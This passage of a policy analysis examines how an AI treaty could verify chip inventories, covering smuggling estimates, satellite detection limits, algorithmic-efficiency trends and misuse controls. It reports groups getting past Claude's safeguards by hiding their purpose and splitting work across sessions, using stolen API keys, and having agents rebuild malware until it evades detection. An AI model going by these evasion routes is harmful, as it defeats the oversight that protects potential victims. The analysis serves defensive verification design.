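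The total has since grown well beyond 20.2 million. The 99 sites that Epoch AI now covers have 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, and the five largest hold about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. If the other sites had the same ratio, all 99 would hold about 17 million H100e, and the world about 38 million. Older sites probably have less efficient chips, so the real total may be somewhat lower.

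Coverage is weakest in China, where an American inspector would most want it. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because they cover few sites and China's infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs and production data that China has about 10 percent of the world's AI compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives an eighth, including compute that Chinese companies rent remotely. Out of a world total of 20 million H100e, the two shares differ by 500,000, and anyone taking an inventory would have to work out how much of that difference is real.

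### The smallest site that a search finds

Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliable satellite detection at 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e. The figure comes from Joshua Clymer's test of software that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The software found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

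Four misses are not many, since software that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten say the 10,000 figure is based on a single open analysis. That analysis shows that outsiders can find sites of that size, but more effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they publish.

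Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out with full confidence a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Undisguised sites of that size do get found in China. For example, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, or about 100,000 H100e.

A smaller threshold also means more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power 100 H100s. Inspectors could visit every data center above 10 megawatts within a few years, but they could hardly do the same for all those above 0.1 megawatts. The larger count also leaves out other kinds of buildings that use as much electricity.

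### Each activity beside what a count can notice

The 3.3σ rule converts the smuggling estimate into a detection limit. A 90 percent interval extends about 1.645σ to each side of the middle, so its full width is about 3.3σ, which is also the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably catch. Epoch AI's interval is 1.3 million H100e wide, which implies a σ of about 400,000, though the conversion is rough because the interval is lopsided. The earlier examples assumed a σ of 20,000, which is a 1 percent error in a count of 2 million H100e. China has about 1.8 million H100e by Epoch AI's figures, so the public count of a country that size is about 20 times less precise than the examples assumed.

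The table compares the number of chips each activity needs with the median smuggled stock, the 10,000 H100e that satellites can find at one undisguised site, and the 66,000 that the more precise count could reliably detect. Training and adaptation are assumed to take a year.

| Activity | H100e needed | Share of 660,000 | Visible as one undisguised site | Caught by a count with 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
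| Small adaptation of an open model (10^23 FLOP) | 8 | 0.001% | No | No |
| Espionage campaign like GTG-1002's | 14 to a few hundred | Under 0.1% | No | No |
| Training run at the strictest cap (10^24 FLOP) | 79 | 0.01% | No | No |
| 30,000 agents | 1,200–12,000 | 0.2–2% | Only at the upper end | No |
| Large adaptation of a stolen frontier model | 20,000 | 3% | Yes | No |
| Repeating Grok 4's training run | 40,000 | 6% | Yes | No |
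| Training run at the loosest cap (10^27 FLOP) | 79,000 | 12% | Yes | Yes |
| Passing Grok 4 with five times its compute | 200,000 | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Automated research reaching superintelligence by 2040 under Plan A | 140,000–820,000 | 21–124% | Yes | Yes |

None of these activities needs 1.3 million H100e, so with today's public information, a diversion large enough for any of them could go unnoticed. If the parties adopted a tolerance of 100,000 H100e now, the median estimate for China would already be more than six times that, and nobody could tell from the count whether the excess chips belonged to a secret program or to a few hundred private buyers.

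The count with 1 percent error would separate the last three rows from the rest. To catch a repeat of Grok 4's run, the error would have to fall to about 0.6 percent. Satellites could help with the two rows just above the last three, but only if the owner kept the chips together.

### Whether a treaty would narrow the gap

Today's gap arose under export controls, which leave a larger gap than a treaty would because only one side enforces them. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, and the Chinese government has no duty to help American investigators find them. Under a treaty, it would have to declare them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter an inventory through declarations, leaving only the rest to search for. A Chinese company with 300 smuggled H100s might well register them if it would otherwise lose them, particularly if the treaty promised not to punish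 anyone for the original purchase.

Inspectors could also enter buildings, which journalists cannot, and compare the chips inside with import records. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's catalog of Megaspeed's sites listed about 86,000. The import records alone would not have revealed this gap of about 50,000 chips, which is more than Grok 4's training run needs in a year. The comparison could not show where those chips had gone, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

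Other differences suggest that today's figures are too optimistic. Dealers in smuggled chips have to advertise to find customers, which is how reporters found them. A government hiding chips for a covert project wouldn't need to, so a detection rate of 25 percent may be too high for it. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling rose from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and a government that expected a treaty could use the time spent negotiating to build up a reserve faster than private traders did. Epoch AI doesn't predict whether the growth will continue, since the United States has loosened its controls on paper but has also broken up several large smuggling operations.

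The smuggling estimate also covers only China. Chinese negotiators would want to know how many chips an American agency could hide, and no comparable figure exists. Epoch AI attributes 71 percent of the world's AI compute to five American companies, but ownership records don't show whether a government is secretly using a company's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

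The available forecasts of how many chips would go uncounted under a treaty are lower than today's gap. Plan A expects that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of chips, which would leave about 300,000 of 20.2 million untraced. It estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent, or 20,000 to 280,000 chips, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 would go unmonitored. These are judgments by people who have thought about verification, and no inspection has tested them.

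The number of unaccounted chips could plausibly fall from around 660,000 to a few hundred thousand if owners declare their chips and inspectors can check them. Getting it below 10,000 would require inspectors to find sites that today's open methods mostly miss. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to inventory if the Chinese government wanted to hide them, because manufacturers' records place them in other countries. Until a first round of declarations and inspections provides better data, negotiators should treat the smuggling estimate as a plausible starting stock for a Chinese covert project, while expecting the government to declare much of it.

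## How better algorithms shrink the dangerous quantity

Better training methods reduce the compute that developers need to build a model of a given ability. A stock of hidden chips that is harmless on the day governments sign a treaty can therefore become dangerous later without growing. If algorithmic efficiency improves by the same factor g every year, the dangerous quantity after t years is

Q(t) = Q(0) / g^t,

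where Q(0) is the quantity at the start. The table begins with 40,000 H100-years, the estimate for training Grok 4, and compares a threefold yearly gain with a sixfold one.

| Years elapsed | H100-years needed at 3× a year | H100-years needed at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 13,300 | 6,700 |
| 2 | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 190 |
| 4 | 490 | 31 |
| 5 | 165 | 5 |

If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, the dangerous quantity falls below 10,000 H100-years after about 15 months. At 6× a year, this takes nine months. From then on, a one-year project could fit in a single site too small for satellites to find reliably. After about seven years at 3×, or four and a half at 6×, 16 H100s could train a model as good as Grok 4 in a year. The Scher draft lets anyone keep that many H100s unmonitored.

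Even a larger starting quantity would shrink quickly as algorithms improve. Surpassing Grok 4 by using five times its compute takes 200,000 H100-years. That figure would fall below 10,000 in 2.7 years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and in 1.7 years if it grows sixfold each year.

The compute needed to train a model as capable as Grok 4 has probably been falling since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, though repeating xAI's run with xAI's own methods would still take 40,000 H100-years. By December 2026, the formula gives about 8,400 H100-years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, and 3,200 if it improves 6× a year. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. A covert project with OpenAI's methods might therefore have needed only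 8,000 H100-years from the beginning.

### Why faster chips need no second correction

H100-equivalents already account for faster chips. If a new chip does the work of five H100s, a run of 10,000 H100-years takes 2,000 of the new chips for a year, but it still counts as 10,000 H100-years. Dividing by the improvement in hardware as well as by g would count the faster chips twice.

Both measures leave out a few improvements. Studies of g usually count arithmetic operations, so they miss techniques that only keep chips busier, as well as the speed gained from 8-bit numbers. The H100-years needed could therefore fall somewhat faster than estimates of g imply.

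Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better hardware makes a stock of compute easier to hide, because the same compute fits in a smaller facility. If chips did twice as much work per watt, a site with 20,000 H100e would draw 10 megawatts, the same as a site with 10,000 H100s.

### How researchers estimate the yearly gain

Researchers mostly infer g from existing models. For each model, they need its training compute, capability and release date. Developers often keep training compute secret, so the data are limited.

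The figure of 3× comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues studied pretraining from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's errors from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. They treated better methods as a yearly increase in the "effective" size of the model and its data, and fitted the rate of increase to hundreds of real models. This approach assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, an assumption Ho now calls clearly false. With updated data, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5× to 64×.

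Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6×. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 sets of test questions, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b.

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its methods and data. To find k, they compared large and small models from the same family, since the developer had trained them all with the same methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore

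g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

A small error in k becomes a large error in g, because k is in the exponent. The three Llama families give 4×, 5× and 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. The central estimate rose to 9× when Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models.

Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's lead author, took a simpler approach in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability level, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measured how fast the compute needed fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was 16× a year, and an average weighted by his own judgment was about 60×.

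Some of Scher's trend lines depend on only two or three models, and the slopes range from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. A critic commenting on Scher's post suspected that two models with wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. Scher left both out and got an average of 44× and a median of still 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method exaggerates progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests, but the critic's forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13×, which Scher also thought quite likely. Scher expected 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

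Ho's 2026 review of the evidence for Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. This estimate covers all stages of training, while the 3× figure leaves out post-training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4× in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time for 40,000 H100-years to fall to 10,000 |
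|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 9 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 7 months |
| Scher, median | 16× | 6 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60× | 4 months |

The estimates differ by a factor of 20, but the times differ by less than a factor of four. Even at the slowest rate in the table, inspectors have little more than a year.

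### Old abilities get cheaper faster than new ones arrive

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed for an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is how much further better methods take the best developers with the same compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that methods may reduce the compute needed for old abilities faster than they extend the frontier. It also warns that the common measure of "effective compute" doesn't separate the two.

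Catch-up should be faster because followers know that the goal is achievable and often know roughly how the leader got there. They can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which must exist before anyone can distill it.

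The parties should therefore choose g according to the danger they fear. If they fear that a covert project will match an existing model, the catch-up estimates apply, and 10× or more a year is plausible. If they fear that it will build a superintelligence, the lower estimates are more relevant, because nobody has built one for the project to learn from. In that case Q(0) is also unknown, so they can use the formula only to work out how fast their guess goes out of date.

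### Whether the gain would continue under a treaty

All these estimates come from years in which developers kept getting more chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that much of the gain depended on that growth. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements. They also compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced.

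Gundlach and colleagues tested algorithmic improvements in small models and used other researchers' estimates for those they couldn't test. Together, these improvements made small models less than 100× more compute-efficient, while earlier work by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of 22,000× from 2012 to 2023. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the size of 2023's models, they could account for a gain of 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scales.

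If they are right, developers got much of the measured progress by running a few inventions on more and more chips, and a treaty that stopped the growth in compute would slow that progress. The later rows of the first table would then be too pessimistic, because each new method would have to work in a smaller training run, where it may help less.

The evidence for this is suggestive but narrow. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to about 10^23. The study also stops at 2023, leaves out reinforcement learning, and relies on other people's estimates for data.

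Better data may matter more than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's best-known public training methods with each year's public datasets, from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods by 3.7. The combined gain was only 1.57× a year, which Patel and Han attribute partly to the small scale of their runs. Epoch AI also thinks better data is the more likely reason that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Progress would therefore probably continue under a treaty that froze compute. Patel and Han also report that Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, suggested automated researchers could improve data faster by testing one dataset after another.

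Inventing a method can take much less compute than benefiting from it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or on no more than eight H100s. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could do in 28 hours at 40 percent utilization. Inventing the Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the gain, therefore took very little compute, although developers needed far larger runs to learn how valuable it was.

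Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests at full scale. The compute needed to develop an innovation is also rising. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, and a typical one that needs substantial training runs will take 10^24 FLOP. Strict caps could then slow research more than they would have in the past. Barnett still concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

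Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a result more favorable to a treaty. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, better algorithms come only from experiments that use compute, and new ideas become harder to find, so halving compute growth also halves the growth of the time horizon in the long run. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they forecast that AI systems will manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

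If a treaty held the compute for experiments constant, algorithmic progress in this model would keep slowing toward zero. An extended version of the model also includes researchers. With the values that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, it gives

ln g = 0.95 × (0.33 × compute growth + 0.67 × staff growth),

where both growth rates are logarithmic. If compute stayed constant and the number of researchers kept growing 1.6-fold a year, g would be about 1.35. The quantity would then take 4.6 years to fall from 40,000 H100-years to 10,000, instead of 15 months. But if AI agents multiplied research labor tenfold a year, the same formula would give a g of about 4.3.

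Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI researchers can't make rapid progress without more compute, and they checked the model's central prediction on only two families of models. A treaty would probably lower g, but inspectors shouldn't rely on a figure near 1.35 until they have measured progress under the treaty. Until then, 3× is a reasonable lower estimate for planning.

### What the gain does to each standard

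An absolute standard forbids a fixed capability, so every gain in efficiency lowers the dangerous quantity. Under a catch-up standard, the target can move. Suppose a treaty permits training runs of up to 10^27 FLOP and everyone, including a cheater, uses the same methods. The best permitted model improves each year, but matching it always takes another run of 10^27 FLOP, or 79,000 H100-years. By contrast, if efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to match the first year's model falls to about 325 H100-years after five years.

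The catch-up quantity is this stable only if permitted developers use the new methods. Under a halt, the permitted frontier stands still, so the catch-up quantity falls as fast as the absolute one. Plan A is somewhere between these cases because it would ban some techniques. If a covert project used the banned techniques and its efficiency doubled each year relative to everyone else's, the compute it needed would fall from 79,000 H100-years to about 2,500 in five years. A project that learned little from others would need more than 79,000.

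The parties should not divide every earlier estimate by g. The estimate of 820,000 H100e for reaching superintelligence by 2040 under Plan A already includes a decade of research progress, so dividing it by g would count that progress twice.

### Four ways to keep the limit current

A treaty could reduce the tolerance by a fixed factor every year. This would need no further votes, which is an advantage because the IAEA has left its own significant quantities unchanged for so long. The drawback is that inspections would have to become more precise every year. At 3× a year, the standard error that inspectors need to catch a repeat of Grok 4's run in the country with 2 million H100e would fall from 0.6 percent to 0.07 percent after two years and to 0.0025 percent, or 50 chips, after five. The main objection is that negotiators would have to specify a rate in the treaty, and nobody knows how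 fast algorithms improve. If they chose 3× and the true rate was 6×, the tolerance would be four times too loose after two years and 32 times too loose after five.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose periodic review, which would let experts set the number from current evidence. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to give one international body exclusive control of frontier AI, also calls for measures that can change as algorithms improve. The reviewers would need access to developers' secret methods and enough chips to test them. Small tests would be cheaper but would underestimate gains at full scale if Gundlach and colleagues are right. Delay is the greater problem, because if algorithms improve 6× a year, a number that stays the same for two years ends up 36 times too high. A government that prefers the old number can prolong the argument over changing it.

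Limits on algorithmic research would slow the fall in the amount of compute that is dangerous. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. The limits would also slow progress in useful AI and subject scientists who have done nothing wrong to intrusive supervision. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that governments rarely monitor algorithmic research, largely because of political and practical difficulties.

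The main objection to research limits is that they are hard to verify. Barnett expects that a state that bars inspectors from its military data centers may also bar them from classified research. Researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and watching human researchers would be much less useful if AI systems could do research.

Slowing algorithmic progress would still gain more time than improving inspections. If inspectors learned to find hidden stocks of 1,000 H100e instead of 10,000, they would gain about two years with algorithms improving 3× a year. Lowering that rate, g, from 3× to 1.35× would delay the dangerous quantity's fall from 40,000 to 10,000 H100-years by more than three years, and its fall from 40,000 to 1,000 by almost nine.

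An expiry date would force governments to reconsider the tolerance, since none could preserve an outdated one by refusing to negotiate. But they would have to bargain repeatedly, and each round could fail. If the whole agreement expired, its limits could also end just when the forbidden capability required the least compute, and a government could hoard chips in preparation. It would be safer to let only the tolerance expire and have a stricter one replace it automatically.

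The parties could combine these remedies by lowering the published significant quantity every year unless a review panel found that progress had been slower than expected. A government that wanted a looser number would have to produce the evidence. The tolerance could fall only as fast as inspectors improved, and governments could see from the difference between the two numbers how much they were relying on spies, whistleblowers and research limits. The schedule should start with a high annual rate, perhaps 6×, because the parties can later relax a number that proves too strict but can't erase knowledge of a better algorithm.

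## Whether to leave misuse to other controls

The smallest misuse campaigns need only a few dozen chips, too few to detect in any realistic count of a country's chips. The parties could therefore leave misuse out of the chip accounts and derive the significant quantity only from activities that advance the frontier, such as large training runs and automated research. They would leave attacks, fraud and weapons to controls that don't depend on counting chips.

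Baker and colleagues come closest to this proposal. Their verification scheme covers only "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They add that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical, since frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025.

One reason Baker and colleagues give for the narrow scope is that a wider one would be intrusive. A hundred high-end gaming cards, which anyone can buy, have the computing power of 33 H100s, so to control how people use a few dozen AI chips, inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody had secretly assembled a hundred gaming cards. They see the narrow scope partly as protection against government overreach.

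Another reason is that inspectors rely on random samples and approximate measurements, so they may not be able to tell a small violation from statistical noise.

Baker and colleagues avoid giving an exact threshold, because a slightly smaller cluster can do the same work in slightly more time. They want the threshold to follow the frontier, which makes their scope closer to a catch-up standard than to an absolute one.

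Their scheme covers some misuse because it applies to running models as well as training them, which makes it broader than an inventory aimed only at frontier advancement. A hacking or disinformation operation that used thousands of chips for months would fall within it. They also concede that a frontier model might be dangerous on a small scale. Devices in or beside the chips might one day show that a model's weights never leave monitored machines, but Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to get around such devices until researchers make substantial progress.

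### Misuse on chips that nobody has hidden

A second argument for the narrow scope is that much misuse runs on chips that the inventory would list under the right owner and address. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A suspected Russian espionage group used Claude against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. According to Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026), an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target American naval forces. These groups used a commercial service running in commercial data centers, so inspectors could have located every chip involved without learning anything about the attacks.

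Some attackers used other people's accounts. Criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters stole API keys, which are passwords that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

We can't infer from these cases what share of misuse happens on declared chips, because Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service. Someone running an open model on a private server would not appear in its report. But the cases show that even suspected state groups use commercial services, perhaps because the best models are available only there.

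### Monitoring and restricted access

A company that runs a model for its customers can scan their requests, refuse some and close accounts. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic's monitoring therefore catches real attackers, but these figures don't show how many it misses.

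Attackers can be hard to tell apart from less dangerous users. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, used 30 hacking techniques. Dozens of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk used about the same number. GTG-1002 was more dangerous because its software linked the steps of an attack with little human help. Anthropic now blocks some prohibited requests automatically on its most capable models and is developing ways to detect these linked steps.

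*Houthis used Claude to develop missiles, test-fired rocket* (Raj, 2026) describes a case in which monitoring worked only partly. A weapons group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and ballistic missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, because the group hid its purpose and split the work into separate sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

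Cloud companies that rent out chips usually know less about what their customers are doing. They can check a customer's identity and how many chips it rents, but the customer may bring its own model. They might be able to tell whether the chips are training a model or running one. Baker and colleagues consider that distinction too coarse for most rules, and it wouldn't separate a hacking campaign from a customer-service chatbot. A stolen API key or rented account also gets around identity checks, because the records show a legitimate customer.

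Developers can also restrict who uses their models for hacking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals keep using its models for defensive work when their requests could also serve an attack. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious hacking with its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because Mythos Preview dates only from April 2026 and the company is assessing its own safeguards.

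The only case of misuse the report mentions on those models was illicit distillation. Vicens and Baptista (2026) report in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* that Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of trying to extract Claude's capabilities. Whoever made a successful copy could run it without Anthropic's restrictions.

A thief who took the weights could do the same, and RAND's findings give the parties little reason to assume that companies can stop the most capable attackers. Protecting the weights also doesn't stop a thief from using a model through stolen API keys.

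### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many biologists order custom DNA from specialized companies. Companies that screen these orders compare each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer is legitimate. Screening works regardless of which AI model helped the customer or where the model's chips were. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

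The US government issued a policy on screening synthetic DNA orders on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. New benchtop machines that make DNA in a laboratory will have to be unable to run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

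The policy won't take full effect until October 2027, and it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bills in Congress would extend screening, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them into one that covers every supplier. Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030, but that is little evidence of how many do so now.

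Several experts quoted in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, point out gaps in the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the American standards agency will get enough money to enforce the rules.

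Attackers could also order from abroad. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. Britain is considering a screening law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American rules to keep selling in the United States. This could work without a treaty, but only for suppliers that want American customers.

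The screening software also needs regular updates. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some protein sequences redesigned by AI got past the software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the study appeared.

### Defensive security

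Defenders can repair weak software and limit what an intruder can reach, regardless of who the attacker is or which chips they use. But AI has made some older defenses less useful. According to Anthropic, the suspected Russian group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. In another attack, criminals started with one stolen developer credential and gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

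Defenses that recognize known malware are therefore easier to evade than before, and a security team that needs a day to respond may be too late. Repairing the underlying weakness helps more, because attackers can't reopen it by rebuilding their malware. Defenders can also use AI to make these repairs, which is one reason to give them access to the strongest models before attackers have anything comparable.

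### Where the other controls fail

The main objection to relying on these controls is that some of them stop working once a dangerous model's weights are public or stolen. Nobody monitors a model on a private server, and the best open models trail the closed ones by only months. Supporters of the narrow scope can answer that a stricter chip tolerance wouldn't help, because a dozen chips may be enough to run the model, and inspectors can't find that few. They can add that DNA screening and defensive security keep working, and that defenders can use the months before open models catch up to prepare. This answer is a good argument against using the chip count to control small-scale misuse, but it doesn't show that the other controls are sufficient.

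A government can also exempt itself from these controls by ordering its own AI companies to stop monitoring certain accounts and by making DNA in a state laboratory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that states may spend billions of dollars to get around verification. Other treaties offer limited protection. Baker and colleagues point out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that countries have notoriously violated it.

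But a government that exempts itself from these controls may not need hidden chips. It could run its attacks on declared chips in a registered military data center, and inspectors would still find every chip accounted for. To catch this, they would have to check what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Baker and colleagues include such checks for large facilities, but a government might refuse them at military sites.

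The objection is stronger for misuse on a very large scale. An attack with a million agents could take 40,000 to 400,000 chips, as many as some frontier training runs. Under a tolerance designed for frontier advancement, inspectors would investigate most gaps in that range, whatever the chips were used for. They would miss an attack with 30,000 agents, and they would have to notice any gap before the attack started.

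### A high figure and a low one

As a compromise, the parties could set two figures. If a country's measured gap exceeded the high figure, the other parties would treat it as a possible treaty violation. If the gap exceeded only the low figure, the country's own authorities would have to investigate, but nobody would accuse the country of cheating.

Take again the country with 2 million H100e and a standard error of 20,000. Suppose the significant quantity for frontier advancement is 79,000 H100e, enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP in a year. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting that diversion, the parties would set the high figure at

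79,000 − 1.645 × 20,000 ≈ 46,000.

An honest country would exceed this by chance only about 1 percent of the time.

For misuse, suppose the parties want to catch a loss of 1,000 H100e, slightly less than 30,000 agents would need. If they applied the same formula to the national count, the result would be negative, and an honest country would set off the alarm about 94 percent of the time. The low figure therefore has to apply to individual owners. Suppose a cloud company has registered 40,000 H100e, and inspectors can count them with a standard error of 200. The low figure would then be

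1,000 − 1.645 × 200 ≈ 670.

Now suppose the company is missing 1,500 H100e. The national authority would examine the company's records of sales, repairs and scrapped equipment. It might find that the company had scrapped 900 without paperwork, moved 400 to an unregistered building and sold 200 to a buyer nobody can trace. The authority would correct the register, fine the company and pursue the buyer as it would in any other smuggling case. In the United States, this job might go to the agency that enforces export controls, which already lacks the money and technology to track exported chips.

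If the national gap exceeded 46,000, the treaty's inspectors would take over. Baker and colleagues suggest that when the evidence is ambiguous, inspectors first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a standing commission of experts, and then check the suspicious sites and companies more intensively. If that didn't settle the question, the inspectors could ask to read developers' code. In extreme cases they could demand that the country switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. Other governments would decide on penalties, as they do when the IAEA refers a case to the United Nations Security Council.

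A right to investigate may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, in which one member demands an inspection of another, but Baker and colleagues report that none has ever taken place. The parties could avoid this by making the first steps of an investigation automatic above the high figure, so that no government has to accuse another.

A government could try to exploit the gap between the two figures. If 50 companies of this size owned all the registered chips, each could lose 650 H100e without triggering an investigation. Together they would lose 32,500 H100e, which is also below the high figure. The government could use those chips to repeat Grok 4's training run in about 15 months, or to run roughly 800,000 agents if the model were small.

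The treaty's inspectors could catch this by adding up the companies' gaps. If the companies' counting errors were independent, the standard error of the sum would be only

200 × √50 ≈ 1,400,

so a combined gap of 32,500 would be unmistakable. The national count's error of 20,000 is much larger because it includes uncertainty about chips that nobody ever registered. Companies would therefore have to report every gap to the treaty's inspectors as well as to the national authority, including gaps too small to trigger an investigation. The American DNA policy has a similar safeguard, since screening systems will report suspicious orders directly to federal authorities instead of leaving this to the supplier.

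Direct reporting would also make it harder for a government to bury an investigation into its own covert project. The parties could add a deadline of perhaps 90 days, after which the treaty's inspectors would take over any unresolved case. But national authorities would then no longer be the only ones enforcing the low figure, and governments that wanted to keep foreign inspectors out might object.

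The low figure would be most useful against thieves, smugglers and careless companies that lose registered chips. It would do nothing about 1,000 chips that a government had hidden before the register began, because no company's records would show them as missing.
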